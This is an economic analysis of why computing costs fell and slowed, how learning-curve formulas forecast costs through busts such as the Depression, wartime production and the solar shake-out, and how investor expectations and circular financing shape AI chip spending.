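The fall in unit costs therefore also depended on rising spending, but that spending grew much more slowly than AI's. Research effort that grows 7% a year doubles in about ten years, while the cost of the largest AI training runs, at the recent rate of 3.5 times a year, doubles in less than seven months. An industry can sustain 7% annual growth for half a century without taking up most of the economy.

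### Did the cost of computing stop falling so fast?

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured the cost of computation from 2000 to 2022. For CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, they matched scores on standard speed tests to inflation-adjusted chip prices, then fitted a trend line whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. For GPUs, they used data from Epoch AI. They also built a combined index, but they had no data on how much buyers used GPUs, so they had to assume how quickly GPUs spread and how much weight to give them. One version of the index uses the share of GPUs in the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

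Their tables report the results as base-10 logarithms, which look like percentages but aren't. A rate of 19.5 in the CPU table means that a dollar bought 10^0.195, or 1.57 times, as much computation each year, so the cost fell by 36%. Converted in this way, the yearly falls in cost are:

| Period | CPUs | GPUs | Combined, supercomputer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | no data | 36% |
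| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) | 21% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% | 13% |

According to the abstract, the decline has slowed only since the mid-2010s, but these figures also show a slowdown after 2005. The abstract's date fits better with tests of how many tasks a CPU finishes in a given time, which reward extra cores. CPUs kept improving at their old pace on these tests until about 2015. Their improvement on tests of single-task speed slowed around 2005, as the end of Dennard scaling would predict.

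The 3% figure for CPUs since 2015 depends heavily on one test, which measures how fast a CPU completes a single task in floating-point arithmetic. On that test, the cost of computation rose about 15% a year. Without it, the average cost fell about 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised the price of chips that do this well, and pandemic chip shortages may have added to the increase. Prices therefore reflect both what engineers achieved and what buyers were willing to pay. The tests mostly cover servers, so the results are less informative about phones and home computers.

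GPUs slowed too, but much less. They suit work that divides into many parallel calculations, so they gained more from extra transistors after clock speeds stalled. Epoch AI fitted a single trend line to hundreds of GPUs and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year, a result CSIS cites. A single line doesn't show the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found around 2015. Epoch AI measures faster growth, 49% a year, for AI chips since 2023, but that period covers only one full change of chip generation.

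### Physical limits that remain

The insulator under the gate is the clearest example of a dimension with little room left to shrink. According to Dennard and colleagues, engineers reduced its effective thickness about a hundredfold between the early 1970s and 2006, to roughly a nanometre. Another hundredfold reduction would make it thinner than an atom. From 2007, manufacturers switched to materials that give the gate the same control through a thicker layer, which reduces tunnelling. That let them keep shrinking the transistor but didn't change the leakage equation that had stopped the voltage from falling.

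Wires have a physical limit too. As a copper wire's width approaches the average distance an electron travels between collisions, electrons scatter off its surfaces more often and its resistance rises. Very small transistors also contain so few impurity atoms that random differences in the number of atoms change the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on. According to the same 2006 paper, a chip with no threshold variation could do the same work for about half the energy of one with a tolerance of 100 millivolts. Engineers can reduce that loss, but the saving is available only once.

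Most recent gains have come from other sources. CSIS credits improvements in chip design, memory, the connections between chips, and software, all of which raise useful work per watt. These resemble the "cleverness" in Moore's 1975 breakdown, which contributed the most to growth until there was almost no wasted space left to remove. Specialised AI chips also waste less area and energy on functions that AI doesn't need. That source of gains will run out too, though nobody has a good estimate of when.

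### Where the timetable mattered

Physical limits ended Dennard scaling despite the industry's plans, but the industry had also ignored the scaling rule for long periods. Critchlow describes how chipmakers kept supplies at 5 volts for about 15 years from the mid-1970s while their transistors shrank. Dennard's rule called for steadily lower voltages, which would have kept chips cooler, but customers had built their equipment around 5-volt parts and marketing staff resisted a change. A new type of circuit that used almost no power while idle put off the heat problem for several years, and voltages fell only from about 1990.

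Progress also sped up without any change in the physics. Bohr (2007) notes in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that new generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and about every two years later. The faster pace followed the creation of Sematech and overlapped with the roadmaps, which fits the idea that coordination helped. But fiercer competition among chipmakers could have had the same effect, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

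Physics explains why smaller transistors kept bringing benefits and why speed and power efficiency stopped improving together in the mid-2000s. Shared expectations explain how hundreds of companies reached each generation of chip technology at about the same time, and probably explain some of the pace. The law also lasted partly because it was revised. The doubling time went from one year to two, and by 1995 Moore was complaining that people applied his name to almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

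## Do falling unit costs survive financial busts?

Chipmakers paid for each new generation of chips out of sales that grew for decades, and a financial bust would interrupt that growth. If costs fall because producers gain experience, a slump in orders should slow the decline. If costs fall because knowledge advances everywhere over time, a slump in one industry should matter much less. Economists' formulas for these two explanations give almost the same forecasts until output stops growing steadily.

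### Experience or time

In 1936 Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aeroplanes and found that it fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. This is Wright's law:

unit cost = A × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is the total number of units ever made, and A and b are constants that differ between technologies. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output. It equals 1 − 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%.

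The alternative is a generalised form of Moore's law that depends only on time:

unit cost = B × e^(−gt)

Here t is the number of years and g is the yearly rate of decline. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two formulas are equivalent when cumulative output grows exponentially. If it grows at rate r, then g = b × r, so we can't tell from data from a steady boom which formula is right.

Suppose producers have doubled their output of a device every year and have made 100 units in all, 50 of them in the last year. At a 20% learning rate, unit cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. If producers double annual output again, they make 100 more units, cumulative output reaches 200, and unit cost falls by 20%. If orders halve instead, they make 25 units and cumulative output rises to 125. That is 0.32 of a doubling (log₂ 1.25 = 0.32), so unit cost falls by 1 − 0.8^0.32, or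 about 7%. The table continues the slump for two more years.

| Year | Units made | Cumulative output | Unit cost by Wright's law | Unit cost by the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 125 | 93 | 80 |
| 2 | 25 | 150 | 88 | 64 |
| 3 | 25 | 175 | 84 | 51 |

Under Wright's law, a bust slows the fall in unit costs but cannot reverse it, because cumulative output never shrinks. A third formula allows a reversal. C. Goddard argued in 1982 that unit costs depend on output per year, since a busy factory spreads its fixed costs over more units. With the same exponent as in the example, halving yearly output would raise unit cost by 25%.

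### How well the formulas forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons, which suggests that experience matters as well as scale. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

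Errors grew with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues used solar data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

These tests provide little evidence about busts. Yearly output seldom fell much in the 62 datasets, and Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that it departed from exponential growth too rarely for them to separate Wright's law from the time trend. Goddard's formula is the only one of the three that predicts rising costs in a slump, and that prediction also went largely untested.

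### Forecasts with known errors

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of the time trend should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. The forecast is then the latest cost carried forward at the average past rate of change, and its expected squared error, in logarithms, is approximately:

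K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term reflects shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term reflects error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes, which had an average decline of about 10% and a K of 0.15. Ten years ahead, the formula gives 0.0225 × 13.0 = 0.29. The square root of that is 0.54, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7 in price.

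That range is too narrow, because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. In 6,391 hindcasts across 53 technologies, each using only the previous five yearly changes, squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implied. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at horizons of up to 20 years. Their corrected formula widens the ten-year factor for solar to about 2.1. The central forecast is a price 37% of its starting level, with a one-standard-deviation range of 18% to 76%.

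Some of the 53 series contain clear breaks in trend, and the measured errors include those breaks. The model therefore allows for ordinary interruptions but doesn't predict when they will come. Beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than forecast. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reports that a 2021 comparison found the opposite for six energy technologies, whose costs fell faster than every method, including expert judgement, tended to predict.

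The same approach works for Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, applied the law to 51 technologies and found that it did only slightly better than the time trend, even with the true figures for future output. Cumulative output is a running total, so it smooths out most of the fluctuations that could distinguish Wright's law from the time trend. For magnesium, yearly logarithmic growth had a standard deviation of 0.63 for output but only 0.21 for cumulative output.

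The estimated learning rates differ widely. The last column below applies each one to a year in which cumulative output rises 25%, as in the example above.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Average yearly growth in cumulative output | Learning rate | Fall in cost if cumulative output rises 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% | 17% |
| DRAM memory | 36% | 89% | 38% | 14% |
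| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 23% | 8% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% | 2% |

These learning rates may overstate the effect of experience. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so costs and output move together even if producers learn nothing from experience. Suppose, in a model by the economist William Nordhaus, that cost falls 5% a year for reasons unrelated to experience, that the true exponent b is 0.2 (a learning rate of 13%), and that demand grows 20% a year plus 1% for every 1% fall in price. Someone who plotted cost against cumulative output would measure an exponent of 0.36, or a learning rate of 22%, and would expect a slump to slow the fall in costs more than it really would.

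### The Depression

The Great Depression is a test of whether progress needs a healthy economy. Field (2026) reports in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* that productivity in the private US economy outside farming grew almost 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, measured either as output per hour or as total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. According to a Hoover Institution review of Field's book on the period, output was 33% to 40% higher in 1941 than in 1929, with about the same number of workers and amount of capital in use.

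Measured productivity growth after 1929 depends on the end year. John Kendrick's earlier figures, cited in Field (2003), *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, showed total factor productivity growing 1.6% a year from 1929 to 1937, slower than the 2% of the 1920s. But 14% of the labour force was still out of work in 1937, against about 3% in 1929, and idle capacity lowers measured productivity. From 1929 to 1941, growth was 2.27% a year. Rearmament had begun by then, but Field calculates that only 2.5% of military spending from 1941 to 1945 had taken place by the end of 1941, too little to have taught private industry much.

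Field attributes the gains to factories completing their switch to electric motors, to public works such as roads and dams, and to research. US employment in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933, at the bottom of the slump, and to 27,777 in 1940.

Electric motors were already spreading in the 1920s, so part of the gain came from knowledge that firms had before the crash but had not fully used. Governments paid for the roads and dams. The figures also cover a whole economy, so they don't show what happened to the unit cost of any one product. They do show that private firms can expand research during a severe slump, though they won't necessarily do so.

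### Wartime production

The Second World War provides a better test of whether experience lowers costs. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, so falling costs did not create the demand. Orders also rose steeply and then dropped, so output did not follow the steady exponential growth that makes the effects of experience and time impossible to separate.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit for US ships, aircraft and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and contract price indices for ten parts of the War Department. They estimated a formula in which cost depends on both cumulative output and time, and found that each explained about half of the average fall in cost. The 2022 journal version has the same result.

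If time and experience each accounted for half of the decline in the earlier example, measured in logarithms, cost would fall by about 14% in the year orders halved. The fall would be 7% under Wright's law alone and 20% under the time trend alone.

One of the products was an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours needed to build each car kept falling more or less continuously. This is evidence against Goddard's formula, at least for labour. But hours per unit leave out the cost of underused factories, which is the cost a slump raises most.

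Other evidence is less encouraging. Mishina studied the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber and found that productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled down production. Lafond and colleagues found that this pattern does not hold across their wartime data, but that the effect of experience varied a great deal between products. For Liberty ships, a standard wartime cargo vessel, Thompson (2001) attributed most of the gain in labour productivity to more capital equipment. Such gains would stop if investment stopped.

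Experience can also lose its value when the product changes. In one ten-month period, shipyards halved the hours needed to build a Victory ship, another standard cargo vessel, yet Field finds that productivity in US manufacturing as a whole fell between 1941 and 1945. Firms had switched from familiar goods to unfamiliar ones, and most of what they learned applied only to weapons they stopped making soon after the war.

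### Chips after 2001

Chip sales fell steeply in 2001 with the end of the dot-com boom. Yet on Coyle and Hampton's figures, the cost of computation on general-purpose processors fell fastest between 2000 and 2005, by about 36% a year. The decline in cost slowed later, when demand was recovering and Dennard scaling had ended.

A five-year average can hide a bad year or two, though, and this one is calculated from prices. Chipmakers with spare capacity may have accepted lower profits, in which case prices fell faster than costs.

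Yearly changes in memory chip costs are much more erratic. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of DRAM cost fell by 0.45 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the cost fell by more than a third in a typical year. If the yearly changes follow a normal distribution, DRAM cost should fail to fall in about one year out of eight, and transistor cost, which fell faster on average and more steadily, in about one year out of fifty.

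### Solar panels through a shortage and a shake-out

Solar modules have one of the longest cost records. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, according to Farmer and Lafond. By 2013 it cost $0.82, about 2,330 times less.

In the 2000s, panel makers' demand for purified silicon outgrew its supply, and solar module prices rose, interrupting their long-term decline. Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, attributed the rise to material costs and other effects and reported that industry experts expected it to be short-lived, so they kept the long-term trend.

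The experts were right, as prices had fallen back by 2013. Farmer and Lafond made a new forecast from data up to that year, and it was consistent with the earlier one. They expected prices to keep falling about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. But the interruption raised the measured volatility, which widened the forecast's range of possible prices.

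Many solar panel producers failed between 2011 and 2013 as prices fell. Solyndra in the United States, Q-Cells in Germany and the main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech filed for bankruptcy. Their investors lost money, but the industry's factories, equipment and methods remained, and buyers got cheaper panels.

Solar is a weaker test of a fall in demand. Over the 41 years that Lafond and colleagues examined, output grew by about 37% a year on average, so the industry kept accumulating experience, and the bankruptcies came from too much supply. Solar's history shows that the cost trend can survive heavy losses among producers, but not what happens when customers stop ordering.

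### When prices and costs part ways

Most buyers see only prices, and a price is the unit cost plus the seller's margin, which can be negative. In a shortage the margin widens. In a glut, a company that has already paid for its factory is better off selling at any price above its running costs than leaving its machines idle, so prices can fall below the full cost of production.

Suppose unit cost falls 10% a year. During a shortage, a product that costs $100 to make sells for $150. Two years later there is a glut, and the product costs $81 to make and sells for $65. The following year, after the weaker producers have closed, it costs $73 and sells for $80. The price fell 57% and then rose 23%, while the cost kept falling 10% a year. Someone who looked only at prices would see a burst of progress during the glut and a reversal during the recovery.

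Lafond and colleagues say that unit cost figures are often unavailable, so datasets use prices instead. Changes in profit margins matter little over several decades, because margins can't keep widening or narrowing while costs fall a hundredfold. But over the three or four years around a bust, they can affect prices more than the trend in costs does.

Suppliers' prices are part of their customers' costs, so when silicon became scarce, module makers' costs rose even though they knew as much about making modules as before. The rise in memory prices in 2026 likewise raised costs for companies that assemble AI servers.

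### Technologies missing from the record

Nagy and colleagues tested forecasts only on technologies with at least ten years of cost and output figures and no gaps. A technology that lost its funding after six years and disappeared would not qualify, so the record leaves out the busts that did the most damage. Lafond and colleagues add that the technologies are not a representative sample and that much of the data comes from published experience curves. Researchers have more reason to publish a curve for a product whose cost fell.

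Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose about 14% a year over the 20 years in their data. They were studying technologies that improve, but they chose them by looking at the whole series, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled could fail their test, and the hindcasts would then leave out the forecasts that were too optimistic about it.

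The effect on the results is probably moderate. Nagy and colleagues included some products with stagnant costs, such as refined cane sugar, and still found that the trends were useful for forecasting. Forecasts for sugar were among the most accurate, since a cost that hardly changes is easy to predict. The larger concern is that a forecaster has to judge from a few good years whether a young technology's costs will behave like those of transistors or those of nuclear power. For several decades, US nuclear costs were roughly three times what experts had forecast.

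Given the long record of falling semiconductor costs, AI chip costs are unlikely to follow the path of nuclear power. The bias matters more for the claim that AI chip costs will keep falling at their recent pace.

### If orders for AI chips fell

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how a slump would affect AI hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so buyers acquired about two thirds of it that year. It also estimates that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, so the cost of a unit of performance falls about 33% a year. If experience caused all of that fall, a tripling of cumulative output would have cut cost by a third, which implies a learning rate of about 22%, close to the rate for solar modules.

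Suppose that buyers then acquired half as much computing power in the following year. Cumulative output would grow by a third instead of tripling.

| What drives the fall in cost | Fall in cost in the slump year |
|---|---|
| Experience alone | 10% |
| Half experience, half time | 22% |
| Time alone | 33% |

In all three cases performance per dollar keeps improving. The figures are only illustrative, because they rely on a short price-performance trend, count performance rather than chips, and leave out economies of scale. Chip factories are expensive and cost nearly as much to own when half empty as when full, so manufacturers' average cost per chip could rise for a time even as their methods improved.

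Buyers might not notice a slowdown in engineering progress during the first year of a slump. Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, which the company can cut if it has unsold chips, so the price of computation could fall faster than the trend. When demand recovered, the price would fall more slowly than the trend while engineering progress sped up.

Costs can fail to fall in a given year even without a downturn. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. For a technology improving as fast as AI chips, their fitted line gives a standard deviation of about 0.32 in yearly cost changes. With that much variation, costs would fail to fall in about one year out of nine, so a forecaster who saw one flat year during a downturn could not tell whether the downturn had caused it.

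Half of the wartime decline in unit costs came with time rather than experience, and for a maker of armoured cars, that half included advances that other industries had paid for. But buyers of AI chips help fund the research behind the next ones, so a long slump could slow both kinds of decline. Chips that engineers have already designed would still reach the market, so the slowdown would appear in later generations.

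## How do investors' expectations shape AI spending?

Orders for AI chips would slump if investors expected less from AI. Their expectations depend partly on earlier spending, because bigger budgets paid for the larger models that persuaded them to keep investing. This kind of loop, in which expectations change the facts they are about, is called reflexivity.

### From self-fulfilling prophecies to reflexivity

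In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that prompts behaviour which makes the belief come true. In his invented example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank cannot pay its depositors, and enough of them believe it and withdraw their money to bankrupt the bank. He noted that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail.

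The investor George Soros extended the idea to financial markets. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, names Merton among his predecessors and starts from the premise that people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly, and that they change it by acting on their imperfect views. Merton's depositors were wrong about the bank, but Soros's investors can be partly right. He argues that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it, and that the two strengthen each other for a time. The real improvement in AI models therefore doesn't rule out a bubble.

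A high share price can increase a company's earnings per share by letting it fund projects with fewer new shares. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year on 100 million shares, or $1 a share, and needs $500 million for a project that will earn $25 million a year. If its shares trade at $50, it issues 10 million new ones and earnings rise to $1.14 a share. If they trade at $10, it has to issue 50 million, and earnings fall to 83 cents. The same project therefore helps existing shareholders only if investors already value the company highly.

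Soros expects booms to build slowly and busts to come fast, because investors who borrowed to buy must sell when prices fall. He also describes a "twilight" period in which people have stopped believing in the boom but keep going out of inertia. His theory allows a boom to end early or to survive several scares, so almost any path of spending fits it until the boom is over. It explains how a reversal could happen but is little use for predicting when.

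### The AI loop, forwards and backwards

Investors' expectations and AI spending reinforce each other. Researchers publish charts showing that compute and capability have risen together for years, and investors conclude that the next, larger model will earn more than the last. They buy shares and lend on easier terms, and AI developers and cloud companies spend the money on chips. The next model then uses more compute than its predecessors and usually performs better, which adds another data point to the charts.

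When investors fund AI spending, compute can keep growing before anyone knows whether AI will earn enough to pay for it. A developer that raises $10 billion and spends it on training adds the same amount of compute whether the model later earns $50 billion or nothing. If investors have misjudged anything, it is more likely to be the returns than the growth in compute.

When the loop runs in reverse, investors expect lower returns, shares fall and lenders ask for higher interest. Developers order fewer chips, the largest training runs stop growing, and the trend slows, which seems to justify the doubts. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a possible trigger in a November 2026 speech quoted in Richter (2026), *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*. Barr said that even if AI greatly improves productivity, returns may be smaller or come later than investors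 expect. A large fall in the value of AI investments would then reduce investment directly and make households poorer, so they would spend less. AI companies would then have fewer customers, which would reinforce the loop.

Barr said that financing costs had already risen significantly for the weaker companies that depend most on outside money. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders had become reluctant to take on more AI exposure after a recent selloff, and that some companies had shelved bond offerings. In the Fed's survey of 23 market contacts that autumn, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. This is weaker evidence of a change of mood, because their worries included AI-assisted cyberattacks as well as disappointing earnings (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*).

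### Scaling laws as a reason to invest

Developers can point to a measured relationship between compute and technical performance. In *The tension between AI and productivity*, Martens, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, calls this scaling law the main driver of rising training costs. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, training data and compute together. They estimated that ten times as much compute lowers the error by about 11%, and that lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again.

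Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more compute. Investors' opinions don't change that relationship, but they do affect whether anyone will pay for ten times as much compute. A forecast of AI progress has to assume both that the scaling law will hold and that funding will continue, and evidence for the scaling law doesn't show that funding will continue. Scaling laws don't predict revenue either, because customers pay for useful work rather than for lower prediction error.

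People in the industry nevertheless focus on compute. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* quoted Peter Gostev of Arena AI, a company that compares AI models, who thought any new breakthrough in capability had probably come from "throwing more compute at it". An investor who agrees has a reason to pay for more compute before it brings in revenue.

### Chip makers that fund their customers

Barr defines circular financing as chip makers and large cloud companies investing in smaller firms, which use the money to buy or rent chips and computing power from those same investors. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports his estimate that these equity investments total more than $100 billion. He said they are a small part of the large firms' balance sheets but critical for the firms that receive them.

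Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. Those chips cost $3 billion to make, so the chip maker has spent a net $3 billion, reports $10 billion of extra revenue and owns part of the developer. If investors take those sales as a sign of independent demand, the chip maker's shares rise and the next deal becomes easier to fund. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

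Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI show how far an announcement can differ from a contract. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to filling the new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). By February 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, was saying that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (*Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, The News International, 2026). According to reports in July, Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre.

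In August, Nvidia signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion, according to *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026). It covers certain lease and power payments at sites that the developer SB Energy is building for an OpenAI affiliate, and Nvidia pays only if OpenAI's side does not. The Indian Express' *What really is the threat to the AI economy?* adds that the guarantee takes effect in phases and under conditions. Investors who had treated each headline as money already going to chip orders would have overestimated those orders, at least for a while.

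Estimates of the size of circular financing vary because they count different things. According to The Indian Express, the International Monetary Fund examined 14 deals made since 2023 and found that buyers received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for promising about $1.4 trillion of purchases. The funding covers roughly two thirds of those purchases, so the buyers must get the rest from customers or new investors. Foroohar's *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* cites an estimate of just under $700 billion for Nvidia's vendor financing alone. That estimate must include far more than cash paid out, since Francis puts Nvidia's stakes in its customers at $99 billion in July 2026.

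Circular deals can also speed up a downturn. Foroohar describes how the network equipment maker Cisco lent money to internet companies before the dot-com crash. Many of those customers had ordered more than they needed, and when they could not repay, Cisco cut its lending and orders fell sharply. In April 2026 the IMF thought a prolonged conflict could slow AI investment significantly and hurt companies that relied on circular financing, though it judged the effect on financial stability modest at that point.

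When a chip maker finances its customers, outsiders can't infer demand from its sales as they usually would, because part of the money behind those sales came from the chip maker. This doesn't prove that the demand is false. A chip maker may know better than a bank which developers have paying users, and early funding can help a sound customer grow.

### Ordering capacity before demand arrives

At The New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI developers have to order computing capacity long before they know what their revenue will be, because data centres are slow to build. He called the range of possible revenue a "cone of uncertainty". Ordering too little means turning customers away, and ordering too much can bankrupt the company. He said that some competitors, whom he did not name, were taking too much risk. Axios later quoted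 him as saying that there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much.

An example shows how sensitive such orders are to the growth a company expects. Suppose a developer's revenue triples every year, it spends half its revenue on computing, and new capacity takes two years to arrive. Each year it orders enough to meet its forecast. All figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Year | Revenue | Capacity it expects to need in two years | New capacity it orders |
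|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 135 | 90 |
| 3, if revenue triples again | 90 | 405 | 270 |
| 3, if revenue only doubles | 60 | 120 | 0 |

In the last row, the developer expects revenue to keep doubling. It will need $120 billion of computing in two years, and its existing orders will bring it $135 billion before then. It therefore orders nothing, although its revenue has just doubled. Real developers would cut back less, because they can use spare chips for research, rent them out or negotiate later delivery. The example still shows why orders can swing much more than revenue.

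Anthropic was cautious about buying computing capacity and ran short. By April 2026 its customers were facing usage limits and outages, and Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose some of them for a time than buy too much. By November the company had committed to far more. Francis reports that its filing for a stock market listing showed $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, against revenue of $17 billion in the latest quarter. At that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, although only about half fall due before the end of 2030.

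### Fear of falling behind

When Anthropic restricted use at busy times, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. Martens reports that companies keep raising AI investment because they argue they can't risk missing the opportunity, even though analysts worry that spending will exceed returns.

The incentive can lead every company to spend more than any of them would like, even if none of them is mistaken about AI. Suppose two developers would each earn $20 billion if neither expanded and $10 billion if both did. If only one expands, it earns $30 billion and its rival earns $5 billion. Each developer earns more by expanding, whether its rival holds back ($30 billion against $20 billion) or expands too ($10 billion against $5 billion). So both expand, and each earns half of what it would have earned if neither had.

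Investors don't always reward the company that spends most. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending on computing, while Anthropic had shown discipline. If many investors thought that way, companies that tried to outbuild their rivals would struggle to raise money.

### Four accounts and their predictions

The boom could be a bubble in Soros's sense, which lasts as long as people believe in it. It could also be the race just described. Or spending may just be catching up with demand, because customers want more AI than companies can supply.

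The fourth treats investors as rational people learning about an uncertain technology. Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi developed it in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), and the effect of uncertainty on prices is easy to see in an example. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, investors want a 10% return, and the payment will grow for ever at either 0% or 8% a year, with equal chances. The value of the share is

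next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

which is $10 at 0% growth and $50 at 8%, so investors pay $30. If they then learn that growth will be 4%, the average of the two rates, the share is worth $16.67. It has lost 44% of its value on news that matched the average forecast.

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, a technology's success can also lower share prices. While few companies use a new technology, investors can offset its risks by owning other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they want a higher return. At a required return of 12%, the share in the example would be worth $12.50. Prices rise and crash much as they would in a bubble, but nobody could have profited by predicting the crash. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in the spread of railways in the United States before 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005. The model covers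 only share prices, but lower share prices also make new investment harder to fund.

The accounts differ most in what they predict for spending when AI revenue disappoints.

| Account | What spending does | What one could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Falls far more than revenue, even at companies with healthy sales | Whether orders stop first at companies that live on outside money |
| Rational learning | Moves to a new level in proportion to the news | Whether later surprises of the same size have less effect |
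| Race | Holds up while rivals keep building | Whether orders follow rivals' announcements more closely than a company's own sales |
| Demand exceeds supply | Hardly changes at first, because other customers take the capacity | Whether chip rents stay high and old chips stay in use |

Only the last row can be checked quickly, and the evidence from 2026 favours it. GPU rents rose sharply, even for old models, and Axios concluded that record capital expenditure was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. But some of the renters were developers spending investors' money, so high rents partly reflect investors' expectations. Usage limits also don't show how much customers would buy at a price that covered the full cost, because a developer that charges a flat monthly fee can run out of capacity by charging too little.

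The race explanation is harder to test, since a handful of companies read the same news and may place orders at the same time for the same reasons. Distinguishing a bubble from rational learning would take even longer, because both predict that prices fall after bad news and that lenders charge weaker companies more. A bubble should also push prices below what the companies turn out to be worth, but that becomes clear only years later. More than one explanation may be right. For example, a cloud company may be meeting real demand while a start-up depends on its supplier's money.

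### Whether efficiency gains raise spending

Cheaper computation could increase or reduce AI spending. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew attention with its model R1. R1 was built on the company's earlier V3, which had matched comparable models with about a tenth of the training compute. Some commentators concluded that developers would now spend less. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

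Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion in an essay published soon afterwards, but not with his reasoning. Rebounds in energy use, it pointed out, are usually too weak to raise total consumption. Drivers of more efficient cars mostly just save money, whereas more efficient use of water has often increased how much people use. The outcome depends on how far buyers shift towards a product when it gets cheaper. With a price elasticity of ε, the amount people buy changes in proportion to price^(−ε), and spending is price times amount:

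spending ∝ price^(1 − ε)

If the price falls to a third and ε is 1.5, people buy 5.2 times as much and spend 73% more. If ε is 0.5, they buy 1.7 times as much and spend 42% less.

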